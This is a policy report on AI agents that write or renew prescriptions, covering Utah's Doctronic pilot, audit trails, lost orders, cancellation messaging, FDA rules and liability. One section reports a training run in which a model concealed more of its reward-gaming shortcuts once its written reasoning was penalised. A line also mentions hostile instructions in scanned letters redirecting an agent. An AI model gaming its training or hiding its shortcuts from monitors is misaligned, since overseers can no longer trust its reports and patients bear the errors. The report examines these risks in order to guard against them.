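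Clinicians and state officials also disagree about who should judge an agent's readiness. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) told the state's medical board that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before it leaves phase one, but gave no numerical threshold. In July, the Associated Press reported that a board of five AI specialists, none of them a doctor, oversaw the programme. Utah has also set up a healthcare AI advisory group that includes clinicians. Whoever decides should publish the maximum acceptable rate of serious errors for each drug group before seeing the results, because afterwards they may be tempted to accept whatever rate the agent has achieved.

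## What must be recorded, and how can a wrong order be stopped?

A hospital can reduce an agent's write access after a serious error only if staff can tell that the agent wrote the order. To limit the damage, they also have to find its other orders and stop them in time.

Suppose the 81-year-old in the apixaban example gets 5 mg tablets when the dose should have dropped to 2.5 mg. The agent may never have opened the new creatinine result, it may have checked an hour before the laboratory posted it, or it may have read the result and renewed the old dose anyway. The order looks the same in all three cases, but each needs a different fix.

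### What the audit trail should hold

| Record | Use in the apixaban case | Place in FHIR |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own identity | Separates its orders from the doctor's | Provenance, as a device |
| The person and organisation it acts for | Identifies who was supervising it | Provenance, as further participants |
| Model version and prompt | Finds other orders from the same setup | Device record and a linked prompt document |
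| Data it received, with the time of each test and each reading | Shows whether the new creatinine was available | Provenance for data used, AuditEvent for data opened |
| Rules applied and alerts shown | Distinguishes a missing rule from an overridden one | Not covered in detail by HL7's AI guide |
| Reviewer's action and time spent | Shows whether the doctor edited the draft, and how quickly they signed | Provenance for the reviewer; time comes from EHR logs |
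| Delivery status | Shows whether the pharmacy received the order | AuditEvent can record sending; receipt needs a reply |

HL7's FHIR standard has two types of record for tracking activity. Provenance covers how a record was created or updated, and AuditEvent covers uses of a record and all other activity. If an agent searches a patient's whole history before drafting an order, the AuditEvent shows the search, while the Provenance lists only the information that went into the draft. Audit logs can also include requests that the system refused. A sudden run of refusals may be the first sign that a hostile instruction in a scanned letter has redirected the agent.

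The working text of HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR* requires only a small part of this. Any record that AI has influenced must carry a label, but the label doesn't show which model was used, how much it influenced the record or whether a person reviewed the result. Provenance, which can hold those details, is optional. A hospital that did the minimum would know little more than that AI had influenced the apixaban order. Once agents draft most orders, nearly every order will have the label.

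Other standards fill some of the gaps. A separate HL7 guide for record systems ties every entry to an AuditEvent, and also to a Provenance record when the content is new or changed. *Basic Audit Log Patterns (BALP)* (2024), from IHE, a body that writes technical guides for health software, includes a way to log which access token a program used. HL7 Austria's *EUAITransparencyIG* (2026) has an AuditEvent format for AI, but the format was still a draft in June. One US HL7 format requires Provenance to name the organisation that a device represents, but that field can't hold a person, so the supervising doctor needs a separate entry.

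Ordinary EHR access logs typically record which account opened a chart, when, and what it did there. They can show that a doctor signed a draft four seconds after opening it, but a gap of four minutes is harder to interpret because the doctor may have been on the phone. Because these logs weren't designed around AI agents, they probably don't include the model version or prompt.

The Security Rule under HIPAA, the main US federal health-privacy law, requires hospitals to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient data, and to give each user a unique identifier. It doesn't list the items in the table, so a hospital could probably comply with a log that omits several of them. Doctronic has promised Utah a log of every decision point, but even that can't make up for patient records that the agent never had.

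### Why the agent needs its own login

If an agent works under a doctor's login, the log cannot show which of them placed an order. Suppose the log records that the doctor's account ordered insulin at 2:14 p.m., while the doctor was with another patient. The agent may have placed the order, or the doctor may have placed it from a phone. If the same account drafted and signed the order, an order that nobody reviewed also looks the same in the log as one the doctor wrote.

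If an agent shares a doctor's login, staff can't cut off the agent without locking out the doctor, or search for the agent's orders without getting the doctor's as well. The hospital's figures on how often doctors override alerts also become meaningless, because they include the agent's overrides. HIPAA's unique identifiers exist to track who did what, and a shared login defeats that purpose, although the rule doesn't mention AI agents.

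A FHIR Provenance record can already list the agent as author and the doctor as verifier, each under their own identity.

### Can the agent's explanation be trusted?

An agent can also record why it placed an order, but it might write "Renewed at 5 mg because kidney function is stable" whether or not it checked the creatinine result.

Google found that a model's written reasoning can diverge from its behaviour during training. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways of scoring well without doing the task properly) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. According to the model's safety card, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), wording about shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share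 of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

This was a small training run that wasn't part of any production model, and gaming a training score is quite different from renewing an apixaban order. But even at the start of the run, the model didn't mention about one in nine of its shortcuts. A vendor could also unintentionally create similar pressure by training an agent to write explanations that doctors approve.

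Rerunning the case is a better test. Staff could change the creatinine from 1.2 to 1.6 mg/dL in a copy of the record and run the same version of the agent on it several times, since its output can vary. If the order never changes, "kidney function is stable" was probably not the reason for the dose. The test requires the stored inputs and the exact model, so the hospital's contract should specify how long the vendor will keep old versions available.

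The list of data "used" has a similar weakness if the agent fills it in. The gateway between the agent and the EHR should record what data it sent to the agent, since that record doesn't depend on the agent's account.

### Orders that never arrived

A perfect record of a signed order doesn't help a patient if the order never reaches its destination. *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue* (2022), a report by the US Department of Veterans Affairs Office of Inspector General (VA OIG), describes how this happened at a hospital in Spokane, Washington, that switched to a new EHR in October 2020. The vendor was Cerner, which Oracle bought in 2022.

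Doctors ordering a scan or an appointment had to pick a location from a menu. The menu included locations the software couldn't match to that kind of order. If a doctor picked one, the EHR accepted the signature, showed the order as successful, and put it in an "unknown queue" that hospital staff couldn't see. The old EHR would not have let the doctor sign.

Four days after the switch, a radiology technician reported missing orders after patients asked about scans that nobody had scheduled. Cerner's support staff found more than 2,000 lost orders the next day. By June 2021 the EHR had failed to deliver more than 11,000 orders, of which 8,531 were for radiology and 2,512 for other services, including appointments and referrals.

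VA clinicians carried out 1,286 assessments and identified 149 adverse events, of which 2 were major, 52 moderate and 95 minor. In one of the major cases, a homeless patient at risk of suicide never got a psychiatric follow-up, later called a crisis line with a plan to kill himself, and was hospitalized. Some events rated minor involved long delays, including a 14-month wait for a patient with uncontrolled diabetes to see a clinical pharmacist. The inspectors didn't independently verify VA's data.

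VA's deputy secretary argued that the radiology orders weren't really unfilled and that most failures came from human error, such as wrong data entry. The inspectors replied that staff had to deal with all of those orders. Even without radiology, more than 2,500 orders went missing. The data entry explanation is also unconvincing because the menu offered invalid choices and then reported success.

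The fixes were slow and incomplete. Cerner removed the unmatched locations in September 2021 and added a warning in February 2022. In June 2022, a VA official told the inspectors that the queue held 28 orders on average, but the inspectors had checked it that morning and found 522.

These were orders for services, not medicines, but an agent's medication order could disappear in the same way. Like those doctors, the agent would see a success message, and it might then write in the notes that treatment had started. The gateway should treat an order as delivered only when the pharmacy or ward system confirms receipt, and alert a person if the confirmation is late. The deadline might be ten minutes for urgent potassium and a day for a routine renewal.

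If an agent gets no confirmation of an order, it should resend the original with the same identifier so that the pharmacy's software can recognise the repeat. Writing a new order could leave the patient with two. The hospital should also compare the number of orders sent with the number received every day. If the agent sent 600 and the pharmacy received 597, somebody needs to find the other three promptly.

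### Cancelling an order at four stages

| Stage | What staff can do | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unsigned draft | Withdraw it | The patient still needs a correct order |
| Signed, not dispensed | Send a cancellation and wait for confirmation | The pharmacy supplies the medicine first |
| Dispensed, not taken | Contact the patient or ward and retrieve the medicine | The patient takes it before anyone calls |
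| Taken | Assess and treat the patient, and stop later doses | Cancelling does nothing about the dose already taken |

An "undo" button works only for orders in the first row. For outpatients, even stopping an order in the second row used to depend on someone contacting the pharmacy. *Impact of CancelRx on discontinuation of controlled substance prescriptions* describes the old arrangement at UW Health in Wisconsin, where a prescriber who stopped a medicine in the EHR could call, fax or message the pharmacy but didn't have to.

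*Pharmacy e-Prescription Dispensing Before and After CancelRx Implementation* (Pitts, Olson and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that pharmacies dispense between 1.5% and nearly 5% of medicines that prescribers have stopped in the EHR. About 34% of those dispensed carry a high risk of potential harm.

CancelRx is a standard electronic message that carries the cancellation from the EHR to the pharmacy. Pitts and colleagues found that sales of stopped medicines fell immediately and stayed lower after one health system introduced it. Ginder-Vogel reports in *Using Technology to Improve Patient Safety* that the share of stopped medicines that were successfully discontinued at UW Health rose from 34% to 93%. Pharmacies are estimated to supply at most 5% of stopped medicines, even though the share discontinued was once as low as 34%, most likely because many stopped prescriptions stayed on the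 pharmacy's list but few patients asked for more.

Both results come from before-and-after comparisons without a randomised control group, but the effect at UW Health is too large to dismiss easily. *The impact of electronic communication of medication discontinuation (CancelRx) on medication safety* (Pitts, Yang and Woodroof, 2022) reports a pilot in which CancelRx eliminated sales of stopped medicines but unintentionally cancelled some prescriptions.

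### When the pharmacy doesn't get the message

*CancelRx implementation* reports that observers watched pharmacy staff handle 59 discontinuations three months after one health system introduced CancelRx. CancelRx transmitted 48 of them. For 44 of those, the system automatically matched the discontinuation to the right prescription, deactivated it at once and notified the prescriber. A pharmacist had to match the other four by hand, which pharmacists said happened when a prescription had moved to another pharmacy or was more than five years old.

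A cancellation is also only a request. In the software that Healthie's *E-Rx* describes, the prescription moves to the inactive list as soon as the prescriber sends the request, but the pharmacy refuses the request if it has already filled the prescription. An agent that checked only the active list before the pharmacy responded could conclude that the patient was off the drug when the patient already had the tablets. Until April 2026, users of one EHR couldn't even cancel a prescription after signing the visit note, according to WRS Health's *RxCancel Enhancement Across Prescription Workflows* (2026).

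Dose changes are a particular problem because they involve stopping one order and starting another. *Ambulatory Medication Change Workflows' Effect on Communication to Pharmacies* tested five ways of recording a dose change in an EHR. With default settings, "change" was the only single-step function that cancelled the old prescription at both the health system's own pharmacies and outside ones. Stopping the medicine and then writing a new prescription also worked. "Reorder" and "adjust sig" (editing the dosing instructions) had different results at the two kinds of pharmacy, and "taking differently" sent nothing to either. A doctor who lowered the apixaban dose with the wrong function could leave the 5 mg prescription active at the patient's local pharmacy.

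An agent could be safer than people here, because a hospital can test which function works with its pharmacies and give the agent access only to that one. The hospital should also block cancellations written as free text. Yang, Ward-Charlerie and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of medication therapy discontinuation orders in new electronic prescriptions*, searched 1.4 million new US prescriptions and found that some prescribers had typed instructions to stop a medicine into the text of a new order. A pharmacist may read such a note, but software won't act on it reliably, and a language model could easily start writing cancellations the same way.

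### Suspending the agent and finding its patients

Revoking an agent's credential stops new orders but does not cancel those it has already written. Suppose a faulty update ran for two days and the agent wrote 400 orders. When staff discover the fault, 60 orders are unsigned drafts, 90 are signed but their medicines are still at the pharmacy, and the medicines from the other 250 have reached patients. Staff can withdraw the drafts in minutes and ask the pharmacy to hold the 90 signed orders. For the remaining 250, they have to contact patients or wards, starting with high-alert medicines. Staff also have to take over any protocols the agent was running, or a patient may miss a scheduled potassium test.

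HL7 explains that staff can find the affected orders by searching for every Provenance record that names the faulty model, then following each record to the order the model produced. They can do the same for a faulty input, such as a misread laboratory document. The search returns nothing useful if the hospital didn't record Provenance, and far too many results if every version of the agent shares one identity. HL7 suggests registering each new model or prompt as a separate device. Staff can search directly for a prompt stored as a shared document, but not for a copy embedded in each record.

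Provenance covers only records that the agent wrote, so it misses orders the agent should have written but didn't. If a fault made the agent overlook low magnesium, the patients in most danger would have no order to find. Staff would have to use the access logs to list every patient whose chart the agent opened, then look for those who should have had an order.

An order found this way may still be correct. Cancelling every apixaban prescription from a faulty version could leave many patients unprotected against clots, so a clinician has to review each case. At 15 minutes each, the VA's 1,286 assessments would have taken one clinician about eight working weeks.

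### Reporting incidents and near misses

VA's reporting system covers both adverse events and close calls, which are events that could have harmed a patient but didn't, through luck or because somebody intervened. Close calls are especially useful for evaluating an agent, because it may repeat an error hours after a pharmacist catches it. A report should include the order's identifier so that investigators can retrieve the model version and data.

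VA also scored how hard each problem with the new EHR was to detect. It rated the unknown queue as major in severity, frequent and very difficult to detect. Agents' mistakes are often hard to detect too. Staff can't report an error they haven't noticed, so a hospital should also search for likely signs of errors, such as an agent's order that a clinician cancels within minutes of signing it.

Hospitals that use the same agent need to hear about each other's incidents. The VA inspectors found messages on a Cerner user forum, dating back to 2014, in which other customers described problems with the unknown queue. They found no evidence that Cerner had given VA usable information about it before the Spokane hospital switched to Cerner's system in 2020. A hospital buying an agent should require the vendor to report serious faults found at any other customer, with the affected versions and dates,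 so that the hospital can start searching its own records the same day.

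## Who may lawfully sign an order, and who answers for a wrong one?

An audit trail can show that an agent renewed the 81-year-old's apixaban at twice the recommended dose, but not whether the agent had the legal authority to do so or who owes the patient compensation. In the United States, authority to prescribe depends on four sets of rules, and a state can waive only one of them.

| Rules | What they control | Can a state sandbox waive them? |
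|---|---|---|
| State licensing law | Who may practise medicine and prescribe | Yes, for a limited time |
| Federal prescription rule | Which prescriptions a pharmacy may fill | No |
| Federal device rules | Which software needs FDA review | No |
| Federal controlled-substance rules | Who may sign for drugs such as opioids, and how | No |

The rules are clearest for controlled substances. To sign an electronic prescription for one of these drugs, a practitioner must use two of three things: a password, a biometric such as a fingerprint, or a separate physical device. An assistant may enter the prescription details, and an AI agent could perhaps do the same, but only the practitioner may sign. The Doctronic and Legion pilots avoid the issue by excluding controlled substances.

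### Does Utah's waiver satisfy federal law?

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires a prescription from a "practitioner licensed by law", or a refill that the prescriber has authorised. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign news bureau that the plain meaning of that phrase is a licensed human, so the Utah programme might be breaking federal law.

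Robert Steinbrook of Public Citizen reads the waiver's effect differently. In *Outrage of the Month*, Steinbrook (2026) argues that without the waiver, the drugs would have counted as "misbranded" and selling them would have been a crime. That implies that a state waiver can affect the drugs' status under federal law, though Steinbrook also thinks it is unclear whether a "practitioner" can be nonhuman.

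I think Gerke has the better argument about Utah. "Licensed by law" refers largely to state law, so a state that formally licensed an AI would have a reasonable case. But Utah hasn't done that. The state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic if the company keeps to its contract, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (Mello, 2026), and that agreement isn't a licence.

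Doctronic's better defence is that every renewal carries a licensed doctor's name. In *Is An AI Doctor Allowed To Write Prescriptions*, the company accepts that AI alone usually can't prescribe legally, and says its system works under doctors' "direct oversight". This defence is good while a doctor approves each renewal, but much weaker in the later phases, when the named doctor may never have seen the case.

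### When is prescribing software a medical device?

In 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. Software has to meet all four of these conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as continuous glucose readings.
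- It works with medical information, such as test results and treatment guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently.

The agency's examples show where it draws the line:

| Software's task | FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Suggest several intravenous fluids from a hospital patient's daily blood results | Not a device, if the doctor can review the basis |
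| Recommend one antibiotic for a doctor to consider | No enforcement, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met |
| Identify likely digoxin poisoning and indicate the antidote | Device, because it gives a specific, urgent directive |
| Calculate a mealtime insulin dose for a patient | Device, because the user isn't a professional and the decision is urgent |

The second row shows the main change from the 2022 guidance. Arnold & Porter's *FDA “Cuts Red Tape” on Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearable Products* (2026) explains that the FDA used to regulate software as a device if it gave only one recommendation. The agency now intends not to enforce the device rules against some of that software. This is less secure than an exclusion because the software is still legally a device and the FDA could change its policy.

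None of these examples involves an agent placing an order, but the conditions give a fair idea of how the FDA might treat one. A draft that lowers apixaban to 2.5 mg could qualify for the more lenient treatment, since the drug's label specifies that dose and a doctor can check the patient's age and creatinine. A draft for urgent potassium probably couldn't, because the FDA thinks a professional making a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have time to review the software's reasoning. An agent that acts alone can't rely on the exclusion, because no professional reviews its recommendation before it takes effect.

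The FDA gives automation bias as a reason for this approach. Arnold & Porter reported that the guidance published on 6 January had dropped its discussion of automation bias, but the version reissued on 29 January includes one. The legal test, however, concerns what the software is intended to let a doctor do. A hospital could buy a drafting tool that passes the test and then give its reviewer 600 drafts a day, leaving little time for independent review.

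### The FDA's position on AI renewals

Doctronic's AI deals directly with patients, and the FDA treats software that gives treatment recommendations to patients as a device. In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, Bressman (2026) therefore concludes that renewing prescriptions this way meets the agency's definition of a device. Gerke and two colleagues similarly wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the FDA should "probably" consider the chatbot a device.

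Doctronic's executives argue that their AI is part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. They wouldn't tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission. I don't find the argument persuasive, because state and FDA regulation can overlap. For example, a surgeon needs a state licence, and the manufacturer of the surgeon's robot needs FDA clearance.

The FDA has taken no public enforcement action, however. Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, had said the agency was "here to promote AI" and would "get out of the way", according to STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now*. In July 2026 a spokesperson said the FDA had not authorised any AI chatbots. That seems to conflict with its clearance of UpDoc's insulin software, which talks to patients. The likely explanation is that UpDoc's language model doesn't choose the dose. Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared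 Its First Patient-Facing LLM* reports that the FDA put the product in the same category as drug dose calculators.

In August the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes its proposed risk chart. One axis runs from giving information to acting autonomously, and the other from limited to severe consequences. Autonomously renewing either apixaban or cetirizine would score high on autonomy, but only apixaban would also score high on severity. The discussion paper also considers testing AI somewhat as medical schools and licensing bodies test doctors, with benchmarks followed by confirmation in clinical use.

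FDA's discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, may eventually lead to a sensible approval route for prescribing agents, but it changes nothing yet. FDA stresses that the paper isn't even draft guidance, and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the paper doesn't settle which AI agents are devices, and that formal policy could take months or years. The comment period closed on 19 October.

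The FDA has asked whether it would be acceptable to know less about a product before it goes on sale if the company monitors it closely afterwards. This question matters particularly for renewals. The answer should depend on how quickly monitoring can detect harm, and missed kidney results might go unnoticed for months.

### The Healthy Technology Act

The Healthy Technology Act of 2025 (H.R. 238) would let an AI count as a "practitioner" under the federal prescription rule if state law authorised it to prescribe and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised it. Representative David Schweikert, an Arizona Republican, introduced the bill on 7 January 2025. PolicySoup's *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025) lists it as still before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

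The bill would require more of Doctronic than Utah does, although people often describe it as loosening the rules. The company would need FDA authorisation as well as the state's permission. The bill's main benefit would be legal certainty, including for pharmacies that fill AI prescriptions.

How much protection patients got would depend on the FDA's evidence standard. The routes named in the bill include the one UpDoc used without a clinical trial. I'd want more evidence than that before letting an AI renew anticoagulants alone.

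According to its title, the bill is meant to "clarify" that AI can qualify, which might suggest that current law already allows it. Bressman draws nearly the opposite conclusion, that the legality of AI prescribing is at best unsettled if Congress is considering a bill to permit it. Neither inference is strong, because Congress hasn't adopted the bill.

### Europe, Britain and China

In the European Union, each country decides who may prescribe. But the 2011 directive on cross-border healthcare defines a prescription as one issued by a member of a regulated health profession, which excludes software as the prescriber.

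European device law covers more drafting tools than US law does. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for treatment decisions generally falls into class IIa or higher, so an independent body has to assess it before sale. The regulation has no equivalent of the US exclusion for recommendations that a doctor can review.

The EU's AI Act adds requirements for AI in such devices, including logging and human oversight. It requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to stay aware of automation bias. The Act originally set these requirements to start on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as 2 August 2028.

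In the UK, the Human Medicines Regulations 2012 require a prescription from an "appropriate practitioner" and list the professions that qualify, such as doctors, dentists, and nurses and pharmacists with prescribing rights. The list doesn't include software, so an agent can draft for one of these people but couldn't prescribe in its own right unless the government changed the regulations. Approval under device regulations, which are separate, wouldn't give the software authority to prescribe.

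China has the most explicit restriction. Its 2022 rules on online medical care require the doctor who sees the patient to issue the prescription personally, and they prohibit using AI to generate prescriptions automatically. The rules clearly exclude a service like the later phases of Doctronic's pilot, but they are less clear on whether a doctor may sign a draft that an AI prepared. Because they cover online care, they also don't directly settle what an agent may do on a hospital ward.

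### Who pays for one wrong renewal?

Suppose Doctronic's AI renews the 81-year-old's apixaban at 5 mg because it didn't have the new creatinine result, and the patient has a serious bleed. The patient could try to recover money from several parties.

| Party | Case against it | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its AI renewed a drug without the kidney result needed to choose the dose | The terms of service limit its liability, or the patient gave wrong answers |
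| Doctor | Approved the renewal without asking for the result, or let the company use their name without reviewing it | The information looked complete, or the doctor never treated this patient |
| Health system | Deployed an agent without connecting it to the laboratory system | The vendor's software was at fault |
| Pharmacy | Filled the order without questioning the dose | The order matched the patient's previous supplies |
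| State | Let the programme run despite knowing about missing records | Government immunity |

Whoever the patient sues, causation may be the hardest part to prove. Apixaban can cause bleeding even at the right dose. If the chance of a serious bleed is 2% at the right dose and 3% at the wrong one, two of every three patients who bled on the wrong dose would have bled anyway. A court that asks whether the error "more likely than not" caused the bleed could reject all three claims, even though the error caused one of the bleeds. It would be much easier to prove that a tenfold insulin overdose harmed a patient.

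**The developer** is the obvious party to sue, but Doctronic's terms of service made that difficult. In May 2026 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy objected to a clause under which the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The terms also disclaimed any doctor–patient relationship and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever is greater. At the reported $4 per renewal, fees would exceed $200 only with more than 50 renewals in six months, so in practice a patient who used only the renewal service could claim at most $200, even for a bleed that put them in hospital.

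The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause without a replacement, removing the denial of a doctor–patient relationship for AI renewals, and lifting the cap for claims about renewals. This was the right response, because a company that sells a service like a doctor's should accept a doctor's liability for it. Doctronic tells regulators that its AI practises medicine, which would keep it outside FDA regulation, but its terms told patients that nobody was practising medicine on them. Aaron and Robertson (2026), in *The First AI Drug Prescriber*, quote a description of the system as one that "mirrors the clinical decision-making process a licensed physician would follow".

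The memorandum was a proposal, so it doesn't show that Doctronic changed the terms. A US court might also refuse to enforce them, since courts are often wary of contracts that excuse negligent medical care, but an injured patient shouldn't have to depend on that. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover software that goes on sale after 9 December 2026, prevent companies from using a contract to limit what they owe an injured person.

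Doctronic has said it carries malpractice insurance covering the AI. Insurance makes it more likely that a young company can pay a large claim, but it doesn't decide whether the company is liable. If the company's terms blocked a claim, the insurer would have nothing to pay. Utah should therefore require both adequate insurance and terms that let patients claim on it. The policy should also cover many claims from one fault, because a bad software update could injure dozens of patients at once.

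A doctor who approves a renewal in phase one has made a clinical decision, and the AI's recommendation is unlikely to be a complete defence. In later phases, the state has promised not to discipline a doctor who is only the named prescriber. That promise protects the doctor's licence but doesn't prevent a patient from suing, so a doctor should ask whether the company's insurance covers them before agreeing to be the named prescriber on thousands of renewals.

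**A health system** has little role in Doctronic's pilot, but it would be a main defendant if its own agent made the same mistake on a ward. It is usually liable for its employees' negligence, and it chooses which records the agent can read and how many drafts each doctor reviews. A vendor will probably try to make the signing doctor responsible. Before giving the agent write access, the health system should negotiate who pays for software faults and make sure it can get the logs needed to prove them.

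Even if the dose is correct, a pharmacy may break federal law by filling an AI renewal, because the federal prescription rule applies to dispensing and the renewal may not be a valid prescription. Utah can agree not to punish Doctronic or the pharmacy under state law, but it can't protect either from federal enforcement. A cautious pharmacist could reasonably refuse these renewals until the FDA or a court settles the question, which would undermine the access the programme is meant to provide.

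**The state** is the least likely to pay for a wrong order, because governments usually have immunity for licensing decisions. Utah can take credit for easier access while patients, companies and insurers bear most of the losses from errors. The state therefore has a particular duty to check that someone else can pay.

### What doctors, scholars and supporters want

The American Medical Association objects that renewals "aren't routine checkboxes". The apixaban case supports this, since the right dose can change while the patient feels well. The objection is a strong argument for giving the AI kidney results and requiring a doctor to review certain drugs, but a weaker one against automating antihistamine renewals.

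Psychiatric prescribing is harder to automate because there may be no test result to check. The American Psychiatric Association's *AI Prescribing Blog* (2026) points out that decisions about these medicines can depend on subtle changes in behaviour and circumstances, which a questionnaire may miss. A patient becoming manic, for example, might report feeling better than ever. The association still accepts carefully designed pilots, but it wants human oversight of higher-risk prescribing, independent validation before widespread use, and clearer liability. That seems a reasonable standard for Legion's programme.

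Mello thinks Utah's experiment deserves serious analysis because the access problem is real. Many long-term prescriptions change little, and doctors get no payment for handling renewal requests by email. But Mello warns that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for other care. A patient who renews a blood pressure tablet online might miss a cancer screening the doctor would have suggested at a visit. Counting only medication errors wouldn't reveal this harm, so a trial should also track whether patients keep up with preventive care.

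Gerke's main concern is that waiving state rules doesn't make an unproven technology lawful under federal ones. Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's acne pilot raises the same questions. The low risk of acne creams doesn't make an AI a licensed practitioner.

Supporters reply that the existing rules also harm patients. Reason's *The FDA's Hands-Off Approach to Medical AI Is a Win* (2026) argues that the FDA doesn't regulate the practice of medicine and that its restraint leaves Doctronic free to help patients. RealClearHealth's *The FDA's AI Double-Talk* (2026) adds that clinical AI could lower costs, and that slow regulation could make the United States less competitive. Doctronic's Adam Oskowitz expects AI to let doctors manage thousands more patients each. The best of these arguments is about access, because a rule that requires a doctor can do harm if a patient's realistic alternative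 is no medicine, even when the doctor would have made a better decision.

The Cicero Institute, a think tank that supports medical AI, has written template legislation for licensing AI medical services. Lawmakers in states including Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills, many based on that template. Adam Meier, the institute's health policy director, attributes resistance mainly to doctors' fears for their income. Some doctors may well have that motive, since an AI renewal can replace a paid visit. But their point about missing kidney results still needs an answer, and many would presumably be glad to hand over renewal requests they aren't paid for.

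Bressman also supports licensing AI, but with national standards. US medical schools varied widely in quality until the reforms that followed the 1910 Flexner Report, and Bressman sees similar inconsistency developing as each state negotiates with companies. To be licensed, an AI would have to demonstrate specified skills before practising and undergo continuing checks afterwards. This suits a general-purpose agent better than a single device test does, although regulators would have to decide when a software update requires a new licence.

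Steinbrook wants state medical boards, rather than commerce departments, to decide how doctors and patients may use AI. The boards know more about the clinical risks, but most of their members do work that AI might replace. A body of clinicians, pharmacists, software specialists and patients would be harder to dismiss as self-interested, and it could set both clinical and insurance requirements.
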